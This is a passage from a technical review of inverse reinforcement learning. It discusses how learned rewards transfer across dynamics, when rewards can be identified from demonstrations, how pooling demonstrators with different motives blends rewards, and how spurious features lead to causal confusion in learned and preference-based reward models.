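The second theorem is a converse: any reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is too strong, because shaping that depends on the next state, s′, also preserves the optimal policies under all dynamics. But the theorem does hold for rewards that are functions of only the state and action. If every action led to the same next state, an agent with the true reward would be indifferent between them, so any difference between actions in the learned reward would be an error.

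### The transfer tests

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. Each demonstrator was a policy they had trained on one known reward, so the tests involved no mixture of motives.

The first test used randomly generated decision problems with 16 states and 4 actions. The true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 otherwise. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward depended only on the state, but it recovered a shaped advantage when the reward also depended on the action. Under new dynamics, the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, while the state-action reward did only slightly better than random actions.

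In the second test, a point moved through a small maze to a goal. The way around the wall was on the left in training and on the right in the test. Only the version of AIRL whose reward depended on the state alone reached the goal consistently. Rewards that also depended on actions encouraged the old path, which the wall now blocked. Gleave and colleagues later failed to retrain policies with AIRL's rewards in PointMaze, a maze task of this kind.

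The third test changed the agent's body. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, running forwards. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward turned the ant to face forwards and crawled on the hind legs, with an average score of 130.3 over five runs. A policy that had imitated the original ant scored −58.8 when moved to the new body. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5.

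The learned reward therefore transferred much better than the learned policy, but it achieved only about 41% of the score available with the true reward. The researchers used the same policy optimisation algorithm with both rewards, so the gap comes from the learned reward, which either favours somewhat different behaviour or is harder to optimise. The theorems also assume that training reaches its exact optimum, which is unlikely with a neural network and a finite sample.

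A state-only reward was not enough for transfer either. With one, an older adversarial method that compares whole trajectories scored −43.4 on the disabled ant. According to Fu and colleagues, the method did poorly even on the original tasks, so it had learned little that could transfer.

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, reached a similar result without a shaping term. Their method adjusts a state-only reward until the policy trained on it visits each state about as often as the demonstrator does. On the disabled ant, it scored 141.1, and their version of maximum-entropy IRL scored 145.5. Their figures for AIRL and for the true reward are the same as the AIRL paper's, so they are probably repeated from that paper and not independent confirmation.

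### What several motives add

Pooled demonstrations bring the training dynamics into the reward by a second route. Suppose a share p_k of the data comes from demonstrators with motive k, who follow the policy π_k and spend a fraction d_k(s) of their steps in state s. The chance that a recorded visit to s came from someone with motive k is then

p(k|s) = p_k d_k(s) / Σⱼ pⱼ dⱼ(s),

and the share of the recorded visits to s on which a demonstrator took action a is Σₖ p(k|s)πₖ(a|s).

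If the demonstrators act in the same environment and start from the same distribution of states, a single policy that ignores the past can reproduce these frequencies exactly. AIRL can therefore reach its usual optimum, with the discriminator at ½ everywhere, and nothing in the training reveals that there were several motives. By the same argument as before, the unrestricted version learns

f(s, a) = log Σₖ p(k|s)πₖ(a|s).

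Suppose that at a fork, people with motive 1 go left 90% of the time and people with motive 2 go left 10% of the time. If each group makes half of the recorded visits, 50% of the recorded choices are left, and both directions get a learned reward of log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. If people with motive 1 make 80% of the visits, 74% of the choices are left. The learned reward is then higher for left (about −0.30) than for right (about −1.35), although neither motive has changed.

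The ratio at the fork depends on the dynamics as well as on how many people have each motive. Suppose equal numbers of couriers have each motive and make equally long trips, but a one-way system keeps most of those with motive 2 away from the fork, so those with motive 1 pass it four times as often. The mixture is again 80/20, and the scores are again −0.30 and −1.35. If the city then abolishes the one-way system, both groups pass the fork equally often, but the learned reward still favours left.

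A state-only reward has the same problem. Suppose the left branch leads to place L and the right branch to place R, and that everyone stays where they arrive. With γ = 0.9, AIRL's reward term g assigns about 0.24 more to each step spent in L than in R for people with motive 1 alone, and about 0.24 less for people with motive 2 alone. The difference is 0 for an equal mixture and about +0.12 for an 80/20 mixture. These rewards don't depend on which branch leads to which place, so they still apply if the branches are swapped, but they do depend on who happened to pass the fork during training. The blended reward also differs from the weighted average of the two separate rewards, which would be about +0.15 for the 80/20 mixture.

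The theorems about disentangled rewards do not cover demonstrations with several motives, because they compare the learned reward with a single true reward. In a larger environment, there may be no state-only reward that explains the pooled behaviour, in which case the learned reward can only fit it imperfectly.

### The price of leaving actions out

Some motives concern the actions themselves. Suppose a courier on an electric bicycle can reach the next corner at the same speed by pedalling or by using the motor, and usually uses the motor to save effort. If the state records only the location, both actions lead to the same state. A state-only reward gives them the same value, so the model predicts that the courier will choose each action half the time.

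The designer could add the last action to the state, but this brings back part of the original problem. In the building with two doors, the training data would include "in X after going left" and "in the dead end after going right". After the swap, the agent reaches "in X after going right", which never occurred in training, so the data do not constrain that state's reward.

Fu and colleagues also found that restricting the reward to states can lower performance in an unchanged environment. They gave AIRL 50 demonstrations of each of several simulated tasks. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with rewards on states and actions but only 891.9 with state-only rewards, while the demonstrator scored 1,811.2. On the ordinary ant, the restriction lowered the score less, from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3, and on a simulated swimmer it made almost no difference.

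*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review connecting IRL with economics, says that AIRL's assumptions are "rarely satisfied in economic applications", where rewards usually depend on actions. If the reward term g can depend on actions, many different splits between g and the shaping term h fit the demonstrations equally well.

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, tried to keep actions in the reward while removing the dynamics. Their method, DARL, encodes the state and the action separately and gives the discriminator only the two codes. It trains the codes to be useful to the discriminator while containing as little information as possible about the next state. This is meant to stop the discriminator from adding γΦ(T(s, a)) to the reward, which would require predicting the next state. The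 state and action are encoded separately because encoding them together could compute the next state. In four simulated robot tasks with changed dynamics, DARL's rewards agreed better with the true reward than those of the adversarial baselines, and policies trained on DARL's rewards earned higher returns.

If the true reward depends on where an action leads, such as into a crowded block, the learned reward must include information about the next state. Removing all of that information would remove the motive along with the shaping. This method balances two training objectives and does not guarantee that it removes only the shaping.

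Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, also learn two codes, but one represents the dynamics and the other the goal. They train each code to stay the same when the other factor changes, so that the learner can combine a known goal with dynamics not previously paired with it. They report better transfer than earlier methods on simulated control tasks, given a little supervision in the new setting. Of the methods in this section, theirs comes closest to the problem of several motives, because the goals vary as well as the dynamics.

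### When a single environment is enough

Other researchers reported poor transfer with AIRL, and two papers from 2024 tried to explain why. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blamed the algorithm that trains the policy. Many researchers had replaced the original algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from fewer interactions and gives the policy a bonus for random choices. Zhang and colleagues showed that this bonus can leave an extra term in the learned reward:

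γα E[log π*(a′|s′)],

where α is the weight of the bonus and the expectation is over the next state and the demonstrator's next action. The term depends on how the demonstrator acts under the training dynamics, so it can mislead an agent when the dynamics change.

The argument assumes that the demonstrator maximises return without any bonus for randomness. If the demonstrator instead follows the maximum causal entropy rule with the same α, as AIRL assumes, the extra term cancels. So the problem is a mismatch between the demonstrator and the learner's model of it, not a defect of SAC itself.

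To fix this, they learn the reward with a different algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and then use SAC to train the new policy in the new environment. They report satisfactory transfer in mazes and on the ant. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) recommends the same combination for another reason. It argues that PPO makes reward learning more stable because it learns only from what its current policy does. SAC can reuse old data. The combination may well help in practice, but it is less clear why.

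Both papers also replace the decomposability condition. They average the dynamics over the demonstrator's choices to get a matrix P, whose entries give the probability of moving from each state to each other state. They then require

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states and I is the identity matrix. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou call this condition necessary and sufficient for transfer. Using random matrix theory, they show that when the transition probabilities are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, the condition holds with high probability in large state spaces. They obtain similar results when some facts, such as the locations of obstacles, are known.

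But this condition isn't sufficient. Suppose an environment has two states, and every action moves the agent to either state with probability ½. The matrix P − I has rank 1, as required, but the agent's actions have no effect. The agent would behave the same way under any state-only reward, so we can't infer the true reward from its behaviour. Identifying the reward requires knowing how the consequences of different actions differ, and averaging over actions discards that information.

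Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a better condition in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and credit it to Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch (2021). Each action has a matrix of transition probabilities. The condition uses a matrix made by subtracting every other action's matrix from the first action's and stacking the differences. If a state-only reward explains the behaviour and the stacked matrix has rank |S| − 1, one demonstrator is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. In the environment where actions have no effect, the rank is 0.

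Under deterministic dynamics, this is the same as the decomposability condition, because each row of the stacked matrix links two states that can follow the same state. Under random dynamics, that condition is too weak. In the two-state example, either state can follow the other, so they are linked, but the reward remains unknown. Zhang, Liu and colleagues were therefore right that the original condition can fail, but averaging over actions does not repair it.

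### Demonstrations from more than one environment

More varied data can remove the ambiguity without requiring a state-only reward. Rolland and colleagues start from another result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch. If a demonstrator follows the policy π under the maximum causal entropy rule, with weight λ on randomness, the possible rewards are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)v(s′),

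where the sum is over next states s′ and v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. A single environment therefore leaves one free number per state, even with unlimited demonstrations.

One way to determine those numbers comes from econometrics. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that dynamic discrete choice models and maximum-entropy IRL are the same probabilistic model. A classical solution by Magnac and Thesmar (2002) uses an anchor action, whose reward is already known in every state. Substituting this action into the formula gives one equation and one unknown per state, and the system has exactly one solution when γ < 1. For the courier, this would require knowing the reward for standing still at every corner.

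Another solution is to observe the demonstrator under different dynamics. In the building with two doors, the demonstrator might also like or dislike the left door itself. Let c be the value of that preference and u the discounted difference in value between X and the dead end. With λ = 1, the log-odds of going left are c + u before the swap and c − u after it, because the swap doesn't change what lies beyond X or the dead end. If the demonstrator cares only about the goal, the log-odds are 0.81 and −0.81. The two equations then give c = 0 and u = 0.81, so the learner can tell that the demonstrator has no preference about the door itself.

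A different discount can serve the same purpose. A demonstrator with γ = 0.5 who wants only the goal has log-odds of 0.25 in the original building, while one with γ = 0.9 has log-odds of 0.81. If both instead liked the left door itself, the discount would not change their log-odds.

For the general case, Rolland and colleagues write the behaviour of two demonstrators as a system of linear equations, with one equation for each state-action pair. The unknowns are the values of the |S| states in each environment. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the matrix of this system has rank 2|S| − 1. They proved that this condition is equivalent to an earlier one by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, but the rank condition is easier to check. If the environment is the same and only the discount differs, the condition reduces to the one for a state-only reward and a single demonstrator.

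In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as the condition requires. The condition also held in a grid of 100 cells when the two environments differed only in how often moves did not go as intended. In both settings, Rolland and colleagues recovered rewards that depended on actions as well as states.

Sometimes no number of demonstrators is enough. If part of the state changes by itself, as the weather does, nobody's behaviour can reveal whether rainy days carry a bonus, since the courier can't make them more or less frequent. For the same reason, the bonus is harmless in any environment where the agent still can't control the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore also derived a weaker condition, which a designer can use to check whether every reward that fits the observed environments also gives an optimal policy in a particular new one.

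In one test, a random wind pushed an agent around a grid. The demonstrations could never identify the full reward, but those from four environments with different wind patterns were enough to train optimal policies for other patterns. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, where productivity changed on its own, two demonstrators did not identify the reward either, but they were enough for optimal behaviour in a third environment with much more volatile productivity. Under the added assumption that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the data determined all three weights exactly.

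Demonstrations are hard to collect, so it matters which environments the learner uses. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose from a fixed set of dynamics. It first requests demonstrations under each of them in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it chooses the dynamics that would reveal most about the parts of the reward where its estimate is least certain. After n rounds, the bound on the worst loss of return across the set shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many dynamics are in the set. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

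### Why the demonstrators must share a reward

Both approaches require all the demonstrations to come from the same reward function. Rolland and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the discounts and, at least approximately, the dynamics. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in known features and that the learner knows how random the demonstrator's choices are. They extend their results to demonstrators who depart from this model, still assuming a single reward. This extension adds an error that grows with how suboptimal the demonstrator is.

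When people's motives differ between environments, the learned reward can be precise and wrong. Suppose the people observed before the swap want to reach the goal through X, while those observed afterwards want something in the dead end just as strongly. Both groups tend to go left, with log-odds of 0.81. The learner then has c + u = 0.81 and c − u = 0.81, so c = 0.81 and u = 0. The learned reward therefore gives everyone a preference for the left door, whatever is behind it. This reward fits both sets of demonstrations perfectly but describes neither group's motives, and in a third building it would send the agent left wherever that door led.

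Observing the same mixture of people in both environments doesn't solve the problem, because changing the dynamics also changes which people pass through each state. The pooled behaviour in the two environments may therefore not fit any single reward. With more than two actions per state, there are more equations than unknowns when solving for the reward, so conflicting motives will often leave no exact solution. Checking whether a solution exists could reveal that the demonstrators want different things, if there is enough data to distinguish the conflict from sampling error.

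## How spurious features enter the reward

A learned reward can fail even when the dynamics stay the same, because it may depend on a feature that merely accompanied what the demonstrator cared about, like the cobbles on the courier's crowded blocks. Such a feature is spurious because it correlates with the true reward in the training data but doesn't cause it. Causal confusion is a learner's reliance on spurious features instead of the real causes. It does no visible harm until the spurious features stop occurring together with those causes.

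### The brake light

The best-known example comes from imitation, in which a learner copies the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees only the road. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on. A driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next, so the light predicts braking very well in the recordings. When the first network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may never brake.

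*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses this distinction in the notation of causal inference. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is close to 1. If someone switches the light on by hand, the probability of braking is written P(brake | do(light on)), and it is just the driver's usual rate of braking. A network fitted to the recordings estimates the first probability, but driving well in new situations depends on the second.

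De Haan and colleagues tested this in five simulated tasks: a car on a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. They compared two learners that used the same demonstrations and the same type of network, but gave only one of them the demonstrator's previous action as an input. That learner needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other, or failed completely. In Pong, it predicted withheld actions better than the other learner but scored fewer points.

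The same pattern appears in another group's results from a driving simulator. A network given the car's past positions predicted the demonstrator better than one without them, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely.

### Confusion in a reward

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, apply the brake-light example to rewards. Suppose the learner assigns a positive reward to braking while the light is on. Since braking switches the light on, an agent can collect this reward at any time by braking, so an agent trained on the reward brakes too much, whereas the copied policy brakes too little. A spurious cue in a policy causes errors when the cue appears in the wrong situation, and in a reward it can also lead an agent to produce the cue deliberately.

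However, confusion in a reward is sometimes harmless. If the agent can't affect the cue, a bonus for it adds the same amount to every policy's return, like the bonus for rainy days in the last section. A reward can also assign very strange values and still rank the policies correctly. Errors in a policy are less likely to be harmless, because a different output usually means a different action.

### A cue that tracks several motives

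Having several motives can make a spurious feature more attractive to a learner. This is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the true reward is the sum of k features, one for each motive:

R = x₁ + … + x_k.

Suppose the true reward R for a courier is the sum of k motive features, such as punctuality, care with the parcel and politeness. The firm's app also displays a rating z, which equals this sum throughout the training data. The learner fits a linear reward, w₁x₁ + … + w_kx_k + vz. If the data are good enough for it to reproduce R exactly, and the motive features vary separately from each other, the fit is exact whenever wᵢ + v = 1 for every i. The true solution has v = 0 and every wᵢ = 1, but a reward that depends only on the rating, with v = 1 and every wᵢ = 0, fits just as well.

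A common way to choose among such solutions is to take the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. A very light penalty on squared weights has this effect, and so does gradient descent on a linear reward if all the weights start at zero. Since every wᵢ equals 1 − v, the sum of squares is k(1 − v)² + v². It is smallest at

v = k/(k + 1), with wᵢ = 1/(k + 1) for each motive.

The weight on the rating is 1/2 for one motive, 2/3 for two and 5/6 for five. It grows because one unit of weight on the rating has the same effect as one unit on each of the k motives.

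Now suppose the rating starts to change without the motives changing, perhaps because some customers post fake reviews. The learned reward is (x₁ + … + x_k + kz)/(k + 1). Raising the rating by one point increases this reward k times as much as raising any one motive by a point, and as much as raising all k motives by a point each. If the rating becomes independent of the motives but varies as widely as before, the correlation between the learned reward and the true one is 1/√(1 + k²), which is 0.71 for one motive, 0.45 for two and 0.20 for five.

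This result depends on the scale of the rating. If the motives are uncorrelated and the learner first rescales every feature to the same variance, the rating accounts for half of the learned reward however many motives there are, and the correlation stays at 0.71. If the learner penalises the absolute size of the weights, which favours rewards with few features, it puts all the weight on the rating when there are two or more motives, whether or not it rescales. None of these rules holds exactly for a neural network.

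A single record in which the rating differs from the sum removes the ambiguity, leaving v = 0 as the only solution, provided that the data contain no errors. If there are errors, a few such records may look like noise.

### Rewards fitted to the right answers

Michaud and colleagues looked for spurious features in rewards that should have been easy to learn. They recorded a trained policy and fitted a neural network by regression to the true reward for each step, rather than inferring the reward from behaviour. There was therefore only one motive, and the network was trained on the correct reward every time.

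In the first environment Michaud and colleagues studied, an agent moved around a small grid towards a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. It earned a reward of 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. The true rule compares two successive images, because the agent hides the block when covering it. But when they measured how strongly the learned reward responded to each pixel, they found that it depended almost entirely on the second image. They suspected that the network had learned a simpler rule that gives 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is.

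The test used constructed images that could not occur in training. With no goal block, the learned reward was close to 1. With two blocks, one of which the agent had just reached, it was close to 0, and with many blocks it was strongly negative. In training, a missing block always meant that the agent had reached the goal, so the network could fit the training data without learning anything else.

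Yet in a new environment with two goal blocks, policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The learned reward gave about 0 for reaching a block and slightly less than 0 at other times, where the true reward gave 1 and 0, so reaching a block was still the best thing to do. Michaud and colleagues point out that if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, the agent would go to that object and earn nothing under the true reward.

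They also studied two Atari games. The learned reward depended mostly on the score display in Seaquest and on the ball in Breakout. Both games show a score, but Seaquest updates it in the same step as the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later. A network predicting the reward in Seaquest therefore only has to detect that the score has changed. When they hid the score, the learned reward for Seaquest became very noisy, but the one for Breakout was unaffected.

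The spurious feature affected behaviour much less than one might expect. When that feature, the game score, was visible, a policy trained on the learned reward for Seaquest scored 712, or 41% of the 1,746 achieved with the true reward. When it was hidden, the scores were 540 and 934, or 58%. In Breakout, where the learned reward depended on a sensible feature, the corresponding percentages were 39% and 35%. Michaud and colleagues report these returns without margins of error, so small differences may not be meaningful. But the results show that we cannot judge how much damage a spurious feature will do just by detecting it.

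### Rewards learned from preference labels

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found much more serious failures. Their data were comparisons between pairs of trajectories, which a computer program labelled using a known true reward. Their largest dataset contained all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 trajectories, which came from a well-trained policy with varying amounts of random behaviour mixed in. They fitted a reward to these labels, then trained a new policy on it.

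The three main tasks used simulated robots. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

| Task | Accuracy on withheld comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
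| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

In all three tasks the learned reward scored the failed policy higher than the successful one, so poor training of the policies does not explain these results. More data raised success in Feeding from 0.057 with 780 comparisons to 0.603 with 52,326, but it hardly helped in the other two tasks.

In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the arm's distance to the target and the effort used, but speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the arm folded up and spun. In Feeding, the learned reward used the spoon's signed position relative to the mouth instead of its distance from the mouth. The two agree when the spoon is in front of the face, and almost all the training trajectories approached from there. The robot learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

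Tien and colleagues then removed distractors, which are features that do not affect the true reward. In Reacher, this improved the policy drastically, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors left in. It didn't help in Feeding, because the main error there was in how the learned reward used the spoon's position, which does affect the true reward.

Errors in the labels made the policies much worse, but this was hard to detect because accuracy on withheld comparisons stayed high. The researchers simulated people who choose somewhat randomly, give more weight to recent events, skip comparisons between two bad trajectories, or make a mistake 10% of the time. Some rewards with an accuracy of 0.995 led to worse behaviour than others with 0.985. In one test with labellers who chose somewhat randomly, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, yet adding more comparisons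 appeared to lower performance.

Reward learning worked better in HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward scored the good policy about as high as the policy trained on the learned reward. With 52,326, it scored the good policy much higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward. The true rewards for Feeding and Itch Scratching add up several terms, for distance, effort, success and the person's comfort. This fits the idea that a reward with more parts is easier to learn wrongly, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it.

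### When the feature for one motive is missing

Another experiment by Tien and colleagues is closer to the problem of several motives. In Feeding, they hid the information about the food from the reward model, so that it could not tell whether the food was on the spoon, on the floor or in the person's mouth. Success fell from 0.973 to 0.040. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. (The comparison starts from a better result than the 0.603 in the table.)

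A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, because keeping the spoon level works whether or not the robot can see what is on it. The reward model also lacked this information, so it couldn't distinguish a full spoon from an empty one.

One can read the result as a case in which the demonstrator has two motives, bringing the spoon to the mouth and not spilling, and the learner has no feature for the second. Suppose the true reward is x₁ + x₂, but the learner has only x₁ as a feature. If x₂ rises by b on average when x₁ rises by 1, least-squares regression gives x₁ a weight of 1 + b, where the extra b comes from x₂. A policy trained on this reward pursues x₁ more strongly than it should, and may increase x₁ without increasing x₂. This matches the learned reward in Feeding, which put too much weight on one component of the spoon's position, and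 on a joint angle and parts of the robot's action that had no bearing on the true reward.

A motive can be effectively missing even when all the information is present. Scratching an itch requires the tool to touch the right place, move a certain distance from its last point of contact and not press too hard. The reward model's inputs were sufficient to check these conditions, but it did not learn the rule even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no distractors. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added a single feature indicating whether a scratch had taken place.

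### Demonstrators with different preferences

None of these experiments pooled demonstrations from people with different motives. The closest test is in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024), which argues that pooling itself creates spurious features. The usual methods label every recorded step "expert", whoever produced it. If most of the data come from people who like a particular route, the places along that route become associated with the label, although the preference has nothing to do with the task.

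Their remedy is to keep each source of demonstrations separate and add a penalty. Let φ be the features that a neural network computes from a trajectory. For each group e of demonstrators, the penalty in maximum-entropy IRL is

‖ E_e[φ] − E_model[φ] ‖²,

the squared difference between the group's average features and the model's. In an ordinary pooled fit, the differences for the groups only have to cancel in the weighted sum. Here each one is squared separately, so they can't cancel. The network can reduce the penalty only by finding features whose averages are about the same for every group.

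In a small grid world, three groups of simulated demonstrators travelled from one corner to the opposite one by different paths, and one group supplied most of the data. The ordinary method learned a reward that overfitted the recorded paths, while the reward learned with the penalty reflected all three paths. In a similar test, five groups of equal size moved from left to right by different routes. Only the reward learned with the penalty increased steadily towards the right, in line with the groups' shared goal. Ovinnikov and colleagues judged these rewards by looking at maps of them and did not test them by blocking paths or retraining policies.

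They did retrain policies in a second set of experiments, with five simulated robots whose physical properties, such as body mass, they changed after learning the reward. When they changed the body mass of a two-legged walker, AIRL's reward led to a return of −3, compared with 4,163 when they added the invariance penalty. But a smoothness penalty, which only makes the reward vary smoothly and ignores who produced the data, gave 3,388. On a one-legged hopper, the smoothness penalty did slightly better than the invariance penalty (3,383 against 3,335), and AIRL alone scored 78. With two other adversarial methods, the invariance penalty had the best average on all five robots in the same test, although the results varied widely between runs.

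So some of the improvement probably comes from restraining the reward in general rather than from comparing the demonstrators. Ovinnikov and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty separately for each robot, and they name the method's dependence on this choice as its main limitation. More importantly, the robot demonstrations came from a single trained policy with random noise added to 30% of its actions, not from demonstrators with different motives.

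### Would invariance remove a motive that only some people have?

The method assumes that all the demonstrators are at least partly pursuing the same underlying reward, and that their individual preferences are noise around it. If some of them also have another motive that matters, the penalty works against that motive.

Suppose couriers choose between a quiet street and a crowded one that takes equally long. Half of them don't care and take the crowded street 50% of the time. The other half avoid crowds and take it 10% of the time. The pooled rate is 30%, so an ordinary fit gives the crowded street a reward of ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85 relative to the quiet one. Write u for this reward and p for the rate that the model predicts. The learned feature is u on the crowded street and 0 on the quiet one, so the penalty is

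u²(0.5 − p)² + u²(0.1 − p)².

No value of p makes both brackets zero, so the penalty disappears only if u = 0. As the designer strengthens the penalty, the learned reward stops depending on crowds. It then describes the couriers who didn't care about crowds and omits the motive of the others.

The data do not show whether avoiding crowds is a motive or just a habit, so any method that relies only on agreement between demonstrators will treat the two alike. It can also mistake a motive that everyone shares for a habit if some people have it more strongly, since their averages will still differ. A moderate penalty would weaken the motive without removing it. A designer who wants only the shared goal may be happy to lose individual tastes, but the minority's motive could be the one that keeps pedestrians safe.

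The penalty can also leave errors in place. If the crowded blocks have cobbles in every courier's data, a reward that penalizes cobbles is as invariant as one that penalizes crowds. The same is true of the rating in the earlier illustration, if it equals the sum of the motives for everyone. In the example with four options, half the people valued one feature and half valued the other, but the blended reward gives both features negative weights. It still passes the test exactly, because it depends only on the total of the two features, and both groups have the same average total, 1.02.

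Ovinnikov and colleagues note that the groups could instead come from different environments or starting points. If the same mixture of people acts in each environment, the penalty is less likely to remove what only some of them want. It would tend to remove features whose connection with the behaviour changes between groups, which is closer to the original idea. Any blending of motives within each group would remain.

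### Interventions and better questions

Researchers in imitation learning have mostly tried to identify the features that cause the demonstrator's actions and hide the rest. De Haan and colleagues train a single network to act with any of the 2ⁿ subsets of n features switched off. They search for the right subset either by running the resulting policies and recording their returns or by asking the demonstrator what to do in states where the policies disagree. On the hopping robot, running the policies solved the problem within tens of episodes, while an adversarial imitation method needed about 1,500.

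This search is hard to apply to reward learning because measuring returns requires the true reward, which the learner is trying to find. Asking the demonstrator avoids that difficulty but was ineffective in the Atari games. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) adds that de Haan and colleagues inserted the spurious cue by hand in simplified environments. Its own method deals with one common cue, the previous action, and needs no interaction with the environment during training.

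Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, present an algorithm that works without returns or questions to the demonstrator. It relies on the designer being able to choose the state in which an episode starts, and it hides features that correlate with the actions without influencing them. They proved that under certain assumptions it never hides a feature that influences the demonstrator. The algorithm requires a representation in which the features are already separate, and they applied it to two simple control systems. Sometimes the real cause is missing from the data. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the road hazard in the brake-light case as a hidden factor that affects both the braking and the light.

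When demonstrations are pooled, there may be no subset of features that is right for every demonstrator. Crowds influence one courier's choices but not another's, so leaving crowds out of the reward is right only for the second courier.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents a method meant to collect more informative preference labels. The method picks the recorded trajectory whose rank would be most informative about the reward and places it in a complete ordering of the trajectories seen so far, which implies a comparison with every other trajectory in the ordering. The paper tests the method on six grid tasks with built-in spurious features. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. Still water coincides with having reached the goal in good trajectories, but the agent can also get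 still water by stopping anywhere.

In a version of this task with lava, the method's average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. Returns from ordinary learning varied much more across the five runs. Chen and colleagues explain that the methods differ mainly in how often a run settles on the spurious goal. The gains were small in two of the tasks, and the researchers call the statistical evidence not particularly strong. The method also selects from a fixed set of trajectories, so its questions can't separate the cue from the real goal if none of those trajectories does.

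### Asking for reasons

A label gives the result of a comparison but not the reason for it. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) also ask for the reason. In their example, a person wants a robot to pick up a box large enough for some toys. Every comparison in the training data shows a large red box and a small blue one, so it's impossible to tell from the labels alone whether size or colour matters. The reason "because it picks up the large box" would show that size matters.

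ReCouPLe represents each trajectory τ as a vector φ(τ) and the task description as a vector θ, and the reward is their product, φ(τ)·θ. A language model turns the person's stated reason for preferring one trajectory over another into a third vector, ψ. The method then splits φ(τ) into a part along ψ and a part perpendicular to it. Training requires the part along ψ to predict the person's choice. In the strict version, the perpendicular part must contribute the same reward to both trajectories. In the looser version, its contributions may differ, but the difference should be smaller than the difference from the part along ψ. A further training term keeps the part along ψ from accounting for the whole reward.

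Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms, including a task where they swapped the colours of the boxes after training. They report up to 1.5 times the baselines' accuracy when the features changed, and up to twice the policy performance on new tasks. The strict version suits cases where a few reasons recur and little else varies, while the looser version suits cases with many possible reasons.

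Stated reasons could help when people have several motives, because they indicate which motive was behind each comparison. A motive that only some people have can still be learned, as long as those people mention it. This assumes that people know their reasons and report them accurately. Even if they do, the method learns φ, so if large boxes were red in every comparison where size was the stated reason, φ could represent colour along the direction for size and still satisfy all the training objectives. The method presumably depends on size also being the stated reason in comparisons where colour and size don't go together.

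### Splitting a language model's representation

Reward models for chatbots have their own spurious features, such as the length of a response or how much it flatters the user. Some remedies target specific features, so the designer has to think of them in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this with CausalRM, a method from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. It divides the language model's internal representation of a response into two parts and lets the reward depend on only the part they call causal.

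Training pushes the causal part of the representation to predict people's preferences while keeping as little other information as possible. A second predictor learns to infer the preferences from the non-causal part, and training adjusts that part to make the predictor fail. The two parts together must also reconstruct the original representation, to keep training from discarding information. Yang and colleagues trained reward models with 7 billion parameters on mathematical problems and on dialogue. They report more accurate rewards, better chatbots after training on those rewards, and less sensitivity to length and flattery.

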